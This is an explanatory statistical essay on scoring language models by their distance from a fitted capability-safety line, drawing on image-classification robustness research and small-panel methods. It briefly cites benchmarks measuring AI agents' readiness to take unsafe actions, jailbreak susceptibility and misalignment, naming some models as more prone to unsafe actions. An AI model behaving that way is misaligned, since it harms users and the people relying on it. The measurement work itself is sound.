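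## When has scoring models by their distance from a fitted line worked?

Since about 2020, researchers in image classification have scored models by their distance from a fitted line, which they call effective robustness. It is the closest precedent in machine learning for a capability-adjusted safety score. Accuracy on one set of photographs corresponds to capability, and accuracy on a second set, collected differently, corresponds to safety.

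### Effective robustness

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Classifiers trained on it usually do worse on photographs from other sources. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses an example to show why accuracy on the new photographs is a poor measure of how well a model copes with the change. One model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new one, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, even though it lost 14 percentage points and the first lost only 5.

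They therefore defined the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new one, and $\beta$ is the fitted line's prediction of the second from the first. This is a residual, but the line does not come from all the models. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and fitted the line only to the 78 "standard" ones, which had the usual ImageNet training data and no method for making them robust. Another 86 models had such a method, and 30 had much more training data. (These counts add up to 194, ten short of the total.)

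Before fitting the line, they converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% is about as large a change as going from 50% to 67%. The points then lie much closer to a straight line.

| New test set | Photographs | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A re-creation of the original test | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in varied settings | 0.95 |
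| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Video frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust | Video frames | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues suggest that the fit is looser on YTBB-Robust because its categories match ImageNet's poorly and because the video tests have few images. The first reason is more convincing, because ImageNet-Vid-Robust has fewer than half as many images as YTBB-Robust but a much better fit.

They also used the bootstrap to show how uncertain the line was, drawing 1,000 random samples of the models with replacement and refitting the line to each. The spread of these lines gave a 95% band around the original. Separate intervals around each point showed the error from testing on a finite number of images.

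Most of the robustness methods added little or nothing on the four test sets. Models that had seemed more robust were mostly just more accurate. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, such as one trained on 11,000 categories that scored 2.1 percentage points above the fitted line on ImageNetV2. But more data did not always help. One model trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below the line.

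### Why this line was accurate

The number of models helped make the fitted line more precise, but the small scatter around it helped more. The table applies the formula for line error to the invented panel, first with the panel's own scatter around the line relating capability to safety, and then with scatter as small as ObjectNet's. The larger panel has the same average and spread of capability as the original.

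| Models | Variance explained | Scatter | Line error at a capability of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 8.0 points | 5.2 points |
| 78 | 30% | 8.0 points | 2.9 points |
| 24 | 95% | 2.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 78 | 95% | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found a relationship this tight among fairly few models. The line explained 97.5% of the variance in results under altered lighting and textures for 39 models that estimate the position of objects.

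The other advantage was that the line was fitted to an untreated reference group. The error in the line therefore depended only on how much ordinary models differ from one another, and a robustness method could move a model far from the line without making the line less certain or pulling it towards that model. In a safety panel, the real differences between models are both what the analyst wants to measure and the main source of scatter around the line.

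The individual results listed by Taori and colleagues imply that standard models typically lie about 0.4 points from the line on ImageNetV2. With 78 independent models, the error in the fitted line would be only about 0.14 points, even three standard deviations from the average. The score of +2.1 is about 15 times that error.

The untreated group also makes a score of zero easy to interpret, as the result expected from accuracy alone. In a safety panel, every model has had some safety training, so zero is only the average of those models.

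These conditions were good but not perfect. Sixteen of the models listed as standard belong to one family, EfficientNet, so the bootstrap band is probably too narrow. The most accurate model overall scored 88.3% on ImageNet, while the best standard model scored 84.7%, so the line had to extend beyond the models used to fit it. Two older standard models scored about +1.0 with no treatment, so the most accurate model's +1.1 is hard to attribute to its extra data.

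A positive score also doesn't mean that a treatment was worthwhile. Some versions of the image classifier ResNet-50 were trained to resist deliberately misleading images. On a test that takes the worst result from neighbouring video frames, they averaged 4.3 points above the line but were 8.5 points less accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50. They had lost so much standard accuracy that the line predicted low accuracy on this test too. A language model could likewise raise its adjusted safety score by becoming less capable.

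### Where a single line failed

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on the standard test scored close to chance on it, while more accurate models gained at least 8% for each extra point of standard accuracy. Because the slope changes so sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy, Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines on either side. Scores on a safety test built from prompts that one model had failed could show the same change in slope.

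Miller and colleagues looked for more exceptions in experiments with over 3,000 trained models. On images of breast tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%, so a fitted line could not predict how such a model would perform. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models without that pretraining, so a single line would have given wrong predictions for both groups.

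They also proposed a theory of when a line should fit. In their simplified setting, a model separates two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, and the new test shifts the clouds in a random direction. If the models were trained without any information about that direction, their accuracies on the two tests lie close to a straight line after a transformation much like the logit. The largest likely departure from the line is proportional to

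$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}},$$

because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to anything a model has learned. The result can fail if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models, or if the training data contain information about it.

Safety tests often violate both conditions. People write jailbreak prompts after studying how models respond, and developers train models on the kinds of behaviour the tests measure. The theory covers only simple classifiers, but it suggests that the close linear fits in image classification came from tests nobody had trained for.

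How far a model lies from the line can also depend on when researchers test it. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) followed models that had been trained on a large data set as they were trained further on ImageNet or a smaller image set. The models rose above the line partway through the further training and usually fell back to it by the end, even as their accuracy on both tests improved. Andreassen and colleagues call it "exceedingly rare" for a fully trained model to lie more than 1 point above the line.

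### How the baseline can decide the result

By 2022, the models furthest above the fitted line were trained on captioned images from the web instead of ImageNet's labelled photographs. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that these models' advantage depended on which test was the baseline.

They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 trained on YFCC, a set of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the new test. When they predicted ImageNetV2 results from ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models generally looked more robust. When they used accuracy on a test made from YFCC instead, the ImageNet models looked more robust. Each group did relatively badly on the test made from the other group's data, so the line fitted to that test predicted too low an ImageNetV2 score for it.

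The ImageNet models' distance from the line also depended on which other models were included in the fit. On ImageNet-R, a test of drawings, sculptures and other renditions, they averaged 2.8 points below the line when the fit included models trained on YFCC, and 9.5 points below it in a similar comparison with models trained on LAION, another captioned set. The two groups of ImageNet models were almost the same size (36 and 37), though the image categories may have differed somewhat between the comparisons.

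Shi and colleagues solved the problem by fitting a plane instead of a line, so that both home tests predict accuracy on the new test. In the LAION comparison, this raised the share of variance explained on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98%. It also reduced the LAION models' average advantage across four tests from 6.0 points to zero.

This remedy would be hard to apply to language models. It requires knowing what data each model was trained on, which the leading developers keep private. It also adds a predictor, which takes more models to fit, and Shi and colleagues had more than 100 models for each comparison. They had trained many of these themselves on subsets and mixtures of the data to get a wide range of accuracies. The underlying problem still applies to language models, because a capability score can also miss some of a model's strengths.

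### A recalculation with 24 models

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) used effective robustness with about as many models as a frontier panel has. It compared two ways for a new model to reuse what a trained image model, the teacher, has learned. Fine-tuning starts the new model from the teacher's weights, while attention transfer trains it from scratch to attend to the same parts of an image as the teacher.

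Ponnock measured robustness by dividing accuracy on four altered test sets by ordinary accuracy. On this measure, fine-tuning was ahead of attention transfer in all three runs. A later check replaced the ratio with residuals from a fitted line, using three different groups of models as the baseline. The table gives fine-tuning's lead over attention transfer. The ratio and the residuals are in different units, so only their signs are comparable.

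| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | +0.0575 | +0.0323 | +0.0181 |
| Residual, all 24 models | −0.0181 | −0.0122 | +0.0525 |
| Residual, fine-tuned and from-scratch models only | −0.0841 | −0.0464 | +0.0421 |
| Residual, the same plus basic attention-transfer models | −0.0335 | −0.0255 | +0.0515 |

Two of the three gaps changed sign. The signs were the same for all three baselines, so the reversal came from the change of measure rather than from the small panel.

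Scoring by a ratio assumes that accuracy on the altered images is proportional to ordinary accuracy. In the first run, the fine-tuned model's ordinary accuracy was 8% higher than the other model's (89.2% against 82.5%), and its accuracy on the altered images was roughly 20% higher. The ratio favored fine-tuning because the second gain was proportionally larger than the first. But accuracy on the altered images rose steeply with ordinary accuracy across the panel, so the fitted line predicted an even larger gain.

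The panel affected the size of the residual gaps. In the first run, the largest was more than four times the smallest. All three baselines also include the same six fine-tuned and from-scratch models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate panels would be.

Ponnock writes that a set of 24 models with accuracies from 82.5% to 89.3% "under-determines" a fit like that of Taori and colleagues, and treats the result as a sensitivity check. The study's main conclusions rest on models of nearly equal accuracy, which the ratio and the residual rank in the same order.

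Even this controlled experiment lacked a usable untreated reference group. Only three of the 24 models had learned nothing from the teacher, and their accuracies, all between 84.6% and 85.0%, were too close together to estimate a slope reliably.

### Do language models meet the same conditions?

The largest panel in Wang and colleagues' audit had 41 models, about half as many as the reference group for ImageNet. Image researchers who need more models can download or train them, but only a few companies can train another frontier language model.

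The difference in scatter is larger. The table compares the shares of variance explained, using squared correlations as an approximation for the safety tests.

| Relationship | Models | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and ObjectNet accuracy (Taori and colleagues) | 78 | 95% |
| ImageNet and YTBB-Robust accuracy (Taori and colleagues) | 78 | 83% |
| Reasoning and WMDP (Ai2) | 100 | 79% |
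| Capability and ETHICS (Ren and colleagues) | 26 | 68% |
| Capability and jailbreak safety (Wang and colleagues) | 41 | 12% |
| Reasoning and HarmBench (Ai2) | 100 | 10% |
| Capability and misalignment safety (Wang and colleagues) | 40 | 3% |

The best-fitting safety tests, WMDP and ETHICS, fit almost as closely as YTBB-Robust, the loosest of the four ImageNet cases. Their close fit is not surprising, because both mostly test what a model knows. But capability explains little of the variation in scores on tests of what models do when someone asks for help with harm.

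*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take unsafe actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and ratings from LMArena, a site where the public votes on chatbots' answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both had high ratings, but Gemini was among the models most prone to unsafe actions and Claude among the least.

Part of the reason is that both image tests measure the same skill, naming objects in photographs, whereas a capability test and a safety test measure different things. Even capability benchmarks are far less alike than the image tests. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of 67.5% among theirs across chat models, which would correspond to about 46% of the variance.

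The untreated group is the hardest condition to meet, because nearly every released chat model has had safety training. Base models are the nearest substitute. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 of them separately and report that their results did not change markedly. That is mildly encouraging, but the results are correlations and don't show that base and chat models follow the same line. A base model also isn't trained to answer requests as an assistant, so its score on a refusal test may be a poor guide to how a chat model of the same capability would behave without safety training. The leading companies generally don't release base versions of their best models, though they could compare their own models before and after safety training.

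Some released systems also have protections outside the model. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) scored 14 models from 0 to 1 on refusing harmful requests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00, but only because filters run by their developers blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The other 12 ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. A residual for either of the top two would measure the filter rather than the model, and neither score could be placed on the logit scale, because the logit of 1 is infinite.

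The same benchmark contains a close counterpart to the original ImageNet comparison. It scored the 14 models on a set of prompts from 2024 and on a modernised set, using the same AI judge. Scores were 0.06 lower on average with the new prompts, but DeepSeek V3.2 fell by 0.20 and Kimi K2 by 0.19. An analyst could fit a line that predicts each model's new score from its old one, and look for models that fell further than expected. Both scores measure refusals, so the models might scatter much less around this line than around a capability line. The residual would show how well a model's refusals carry over to new prompts, not how safe the model is for its capability.

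## What can be done with so few models?

Analysts of frontier language models lack the large, untreated and tightly clustered reference group that image researchers had. They can still report how uncertain an adjusted score is, keep old scores from changing and get more information from the models they have. For some purposes, they can avoid fitting a line.

### Publishing an interval that includes line error

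An analyst can fit the line without the model being scored, so that the model doesn't pull its own prediction towards itself. The adjusted score is then the leave-one-out residual $d_i$, with an approximate 95% interval of

$$d_i \pm t\,\sqrt{\nu^2 + s_{(i)}^2\,\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the item noise in the model's own score, $h_i$ is its leverage in the full panel, and $s_{(i)}$ is the scatter of the other models around the line fitted to them. The second term under the root is line error. The multiplier $t$ is 2.08 for a panel of 24.

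The table compares this with an interval for item noise alone, assuming item noise of 3 points in the invented panel.

| Model | Ordinary residual, item noise only | Leave-one-out residual, item noise and line error |
|---|---|---|
| A (capability 70) | +6 (+0.1 to +11.9) | +7.6 (−3.0 to +18.2) |
| B (capability 40) | +9 (+3.1 to +14.9) | +9.8 (+1.8 to +17.8) |

A reader would conclude from the narrower interval that model A is safer than the norm for its capability, but the wider interval shows that the panel's data can't establish this.

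The formula assumes that the models are independent. To allow for related models, an analyst can draw developers at random with replacement, refit the line to all of those developers' models, and repeat this many times. Wang and colleagues did this for the adjusted correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak safety. With eight developers, the 95% interval ran from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90, the interval would have run from −0.22 to 0.90. Resampling developers therefore doesn't account for the uncertainty from missing models. With so few developers, it also tends to make the intervals too narrow.

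Publishing an interval doesn't reduce error, but it takes little effort and would improve on current practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the lack of uncertainty estimates as part of the status quo in AI evaluation. It also raises, but doesn't test, the possibility that users would ignore well-calibrated intervals when making decisions. Adjusted scores carry this risk because a leaderboard sorted by residual ranks one model above another however wide their intervals are.

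### Freezing the panel

A frozen panel is a fixed list of models with fixed scores and a fixed line. The analyst publishes it as version 1, scores new models against it without adding them to the fit, and releases version 2 on an announced date. Old scores don't change within a version. A developer also knows before training that a model with a capability of 80 will need a safety score above 75 to get a positive adjusted score.

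Analysts also have to freeze the capability scale. Wang and colleagues fixed theirs before comparing their original models with the new ones, so that a change of scale could not be mistaken for a change in the relation between capability and safety scores. They saved their logs so that others could repeat the analysis but, as is often the case, could not fully pin the model versions and hosting behind the names they used.

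Freezing the line preserves its error. If the version 1 line is 5 points too low at a capability of 80, every new model at that capability looks 5 points too safe. Averaging ten such models does not reduce the error, because they all share it. Line error also grows as new models move beyond the panel's range, even if the true relation stays straight. In the invented panel, it is 5.2 points at a capability of 80, 6.7 at 90 and 8.3 at 100.

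When version 2 comes out, the analyst can publish every model's score on both versions. Model A might score +6 on version 1 and +1.9 on version 2, and readers could see that the whole change came from the line. Frequent new versions would bring back the instability that freezing was meant to prevent, while rare ones would leave frontier models far outside the panel.

### Letting developers share information

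Fitting a single line to all models assumes that a developer's fifth model is as informative as another developer's first. Fitting a separate line for each developer avoids this, but each line would often be based on only four or five models, too few to estimate a slope reliably.

Partial pooling is a compromise. Each developer gets its own line, but the model assumes that these lines resemble one another. For model $i$ from developer $j$,

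$$y_{ij} = (\beta_0 + u_j) + (\beta_1 + v_j)(x_{ij}-\bar{x}) + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

$$u_j \sim N(0,\sigma_u^2), \qquad v_j \sim N(0,\sigma_v^2), \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The common line has height $\beta_0$ at average capability and slope $\beta_1$. The terms $u_j$ and $v_j$ are the developer's departures from that height and slope, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the model's distance from its developer's line. Statisticians call this a hierarchical model because it has one distribution for developers and another for the models within each developer. All developers share one line if $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are both zero, and the lines are effectively separate if both are very large.

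Suppose the common line is known, developers differ only in height, and one developer's $m$ models lie $D$ points above the line on average. The estimate of that developer's departure is

$$D \times \frac{m\sigma_u^2}{m\sigma_u^2+\sigma^2}.$$

With a scatter of 8 points and a within-developer correlation of 0.5, $\sigma_u^2$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 32. A developer whose four models average 10 points above the line gets an estimate of 8 points, and a developer with a single model 10 points above the line gets 5. The method pulls estimates closer to the line when a developer has few models, so it underrates a new developer that really is unusually safe.

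Researchers already use hierarchical models to analyze language-model benchmarks. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which studies how mathematical ability carries over between languages, includes a term for each model family so that a family with many versions does not count as many independent observations. In a test of AI agents, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling groups. It also reports that AI evaluations still rarely use hierarchical models.

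A simpler version lets developers differ in height but gives them all the same slope. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to predict how benchmark scores rise with model size and training data. Because the slopes were shared, one small model was enough to estimate a new family's height, and the predictions for its larger models were competitive with other methods. But to predict results on a test of AI agents, *Sloth* had to drop the separate heights to avoid overfitting.

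Different slopes are harder to estimate. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and let the effect of model size vary with the benchmark, the contributor and other characteristics. They measured the reliability of the average slope $\beta$ as

$$\frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \text{variance of the slopes}},$$

which came to 0.53. The slopes therefore varied by almost as much as the average slope itself. The reliability rose to 0.97 when they estimated an underlying general ability instead of using raw scores. But when they also tried to estimate how heights and slopes were correlated, the fit was singular, which means that the data could not determine all the quantities in the model. A panel of 24 can support far less.

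A large number of questions doesn't make up for having few models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) built a test with more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages. They used a Bayesian regression on about 20 open-weight models to check whether larger models have a smaller gap between English and other languages. Larger models were more accurate, but the interval for the change in the gap included zero.

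Partial pooling mainly reduces the error from giving too much weight to developers with many models. Analysts who use it also have to say whether they measure a model's distance from the common line or from its developer's own line. Only the distance from the common line includes the developer's general caution, so measuring from the developer's own line could make a careless company's models look ordinary.

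### Why the prior matters most when developers are few

The model estimates $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ from the differences between developers. With six developers, these estimates are about as uncertain as a clustered standard error, even if the analyst knows each developer's departure exactly. The data therefore provide little information about how strongly to pool, so a Bayesian analysis depends heavily on the prior, a probability distribution that describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. With 60 developers, the data would outweigh most reasonable priors.

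*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), the UK AI Security Institute's framework for evaluating AI, recommends mildly informative priors that the data can easily overturn. One of its examples shows how hard it is to judge whether a prior is mild enough when there are few groups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, about 1.8 apart on the logit scale, but the prior for the spread between the two subjects had a scale of only 0.1. With more than 1,000 answers in each subject, that prior barely affects the two scores, but it can make their overall average look too certain, because the average is estimated from only two subjects.

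A prior on the common slope can also change a ranking. If the prior is normal, centred on zero with standard deviation $\omega$, it multiplies the fitted slope by

$$\frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+\mathrm{SE}(b_1)^2}.$$

The table applies this to the single line in the invented panel, whose slope of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.16.

| Prior for the slope | Resulting slope | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
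| None | 0.50 | +6 | +9 |
| Probably between −1 and 1 ($\omega = 0.5$) | 0.45 | +7.0 | +8.5 |
| Probably between −0.4 and 0.4 ($\omega = 0.2$) | 0.30 | +10 | +7 |

An analyst who strongly doubts that capability affects this benchmark would rank A first, and one with a weaker opinion would rank B first. Both priors would have more influence if the slope's standard error were larger, as it could be with related models. An analyst should therefore choose the prior before seeing the safety scores and publish the results under other reasonable priors.

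A prior can help, but only if it is roughly right. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) describes a three-task benchmark where a resampling interval fails to detect a real difference between two models. One of the tasks has few questions, and a hierarchical model with prior information about the tasks reduces the noise from it.

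Partial pooling also can't correct an error that all the groups share. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested language models as a source of priors for regressions. In one test that used answers from a single vendor, the hierarchical model's intervals covered the true coefficients 64% of the time with one answer and 12% with 20 answers. More answers made the intervals narrower but left the shared error in place. According to the paper, the variance of a common estimate also can't fall below the variance between groups divided by the number of groups, unless the prior supplies the missing information. The same limit applies when the groups are developers. If the slopes of six developers had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the common slope would be at least 0.08, no matter how many models each developer released.

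### Enlarging the panel

Adding open-weight models is the easiest way to enlarge a panel, but most would be weaker than the frontier models already in it. Suppose an analyst adds 24 independent open-weight models to the invented panel, and their capability scores average 40 with the same spread as those of the original models. The table gives the typical error in estimating the line that describes frontier models, including both random error and any systematic error from the added models.

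| Added models | Error at a capability of 50 | Error at a capability of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 24 that follow the same line | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 24 that are 10 points less safe at every capability | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 24 with a slope of 1.0 instead of 0.5 | 1.6 | 8.0 |

If the added models follow the same line, they reduce the error everywhere. If they are uniformly less safe, they make the line much worse near the middle but still improve it slightly at the top. A steeper slope does the most damage at the top, because the line carries it forward to capabilities that few models have. (In that row, the added models fit the frontier line at their average capability of 40.)

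A difference of only 0.25 between the two groups' slopes would cancel the benefit at a capability of 80. The analyst could not reliably detect this difference, because its estimate has a standard error of 0.23. The analyst therefore has to judge whether the groups are comparable mainly from knowledge about the models, such as whether they had similar safety training and whether weaker models fail the test because they lack the ability to pass it.

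Variants are even easier to add. Open-weight models often come in fine-tuned versions, merges that combine the weights of several models, and quantized copies that store weights less precisely to save memory. Hardy and colleagues warn that these entries are not independent models, so they make results look too precise and favor the families with the most variants. If an analyst added three nearly identical quantized copies of every model in the invented panel, standard software would report a line error of about 2.5 points at a capability of 80, although the true error would still be 5.2.

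### Comparing models of nearly equal capability

The fitted line adjusts the safety scores of two equally capable models by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference between them, and item noise is the main error left. If their capability scores differ slightly, the line has a small effect. For a 2-point gap in capability, a slope between 0.16 and 0.84 changes the difference in safety scores by 0.3 to 1.7 points.

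This kind of comparison can reveal large differences. Among the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested, misalignment safety ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 and jailbreak safety from 0.45 to 0.99. Even between the closely matched o3-mini and Grok-4.3, the gap in misalignment safety is at least four times its standard error, although it may not hold for other kinds of misconduct.

A matched comparison shows which of two models of similar capability is safer, but not whether either is safer than a weaker or stronger model, or whether both are unusually unsafe for their capability. Good matches are also scarce at the frontier. If capability is normally distributed in the invented panel, a model with a capability score of 50 has about four others within 2 points on average, while a model at 70 has 0.5.

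Developers can use versions saved during training to match models on capability in ways that outsiders can't. In the experiments on attention transfer, Ponnock saved each image model every five epochs (passes through the training data) and compared versions that had reached the same accuracy. A language-model developer could compare equally capable saved versions of two models, but only if both versions had already gone through safety training.

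### Testing one model before and after a safety intervention

Another way to avoid relying on the fitted line is to test the same model before and after a change in its safety training. The model serves as its own baseline, so the developer's usual caution and most of the model's particular strengths cancel out. Asking the same questions both times also removes much of the noise that comes from the choice of questions.

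The intervention may also change capability. Maia Polo and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training improved instruction following in every family they plotted, but its effect on reasoning varied. An analyst should therefore measure capability before and after the intervention and correct for any change.

Suppose an intervention raises a model's safety score from 70 to 78 and lowers its capability score from 72 to 68. With a slope between 0.16 and 0.84, the drop in capability should lower the safety score by 0.6 to 3.4 points. The adjusted improvement is therefore 8.6 to 11.4 points, before accounting for item noise. The slope is as uncertain as before, but it multiplies a capability difference of only 4 points.

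This design shows whether an intervention changed one model's behaviour on a test. It can't rank different developers' models, because their starting points differ. A model that improves from 50 to 65 gains more than one that improves from 85 to 90, but it is still less safe. To find out whether the intervention works in general, researchers would have to try it on many models, ideally from several developers, and there are too few independent models for that.

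Even for one model, the result of a single before-and-after test may reflect chance variation in training. When Ponnock trained image models with the same method and stopping rule, changing only the random seed, some runs stopped 145 epochs apart and differed in measured robustness. Repeating the intervention would show how much of a result is due to chance, but this could be very expensive for a frontier model. Outsiders usually can't run the test because they don't have the version from before the intervention.

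### Reporting safety and capability side by side

An analyst can also publish the capability and safety scores without the adjustment, so that no model's safety score depends on the other models in the panel. A buyer would then see that model A is more capable and safer than model B on this test. The adjusted scores obscure this by putting B ahead.

Side-by-side capability and safety scores show what each model can do and how safely it behaves, but not whether a model is safer than its capability would predict or how much safety is worth giving up for more capability. If the analyst plots the scores, readers will probably still imagine a trend line through the points, without an uncertainty interval around it.

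### Reporting the new model at a capability of 80

The new model from the earlier example has a capability of 80 and a safety score of 95. The old line predicts a safety score of 75, so the adjusted score is +20. Because that line was fitted without the new model, the adjusted score needs no leave-one-out correction. A full report might look like this.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Safety score on the named benchmark | 95 |
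| Capability score | 80 |
| Panel | Version 1: 24 models, new model excluded |
| Capability-adjusted safety score | +20 |
| 95% interval for the adjusted score | +7.6 to +32.4 |
| 95% prediction interval for an ordinary model's safety score | 55.3 to 94.7 |

The interval for the adjusted score accounts for item noise and line error. It is entirely above zero, which is good evidence that the new model is safer than the norm for its capability. That alone doesn't make the model unusual, because about half of all models are above the norm.

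The prediction interval shows how far an ordinary model, meaning another one from the same population as the panel, might lie from the fitted line. It extends on each side of 75 by

$$t\,s\,\sqrt{1+g} = 2.07 \times 8 \times \sqrt{1.417} \approx 19.7 \text{ points}.$$

The 1 under the root represents the ordinary scatter of models, which already includes item noise, and $g$ is the line error. If the line were known exactly and the scatter were known to be 8 points, the interval would be only ±15.7, and a residual of +20 would be clearly outside it. With 24 models, the new model's score of 95 is less than half a point outside the range.

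About 4.7% of ordinary models would score at least 20 points from the line. If analysts checked ten ordinary new models at this capability, there would be a roughly 40% chance that at least one fell outside the 95% range, assuming the checks are independent. The prediction interval also assumes that the panel's models are independent. If they gave only as much information about the line as 10 independent models, the interval would widen to at least ±23.7, and the new model would fall inside it.

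It would therefore be a mistake to call the model exceptional at 95 and ordinary at 94. Luettgau and colleagues make a similar point about capability tests: if the danger threshold is 25%, it would be odd to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. Also, if the safety benchmark's maximum score is 100, even a perfect score would be only 5.3 points above the range for ordinary models, so the test could hardly identify an exceptionally safe model at this capability.
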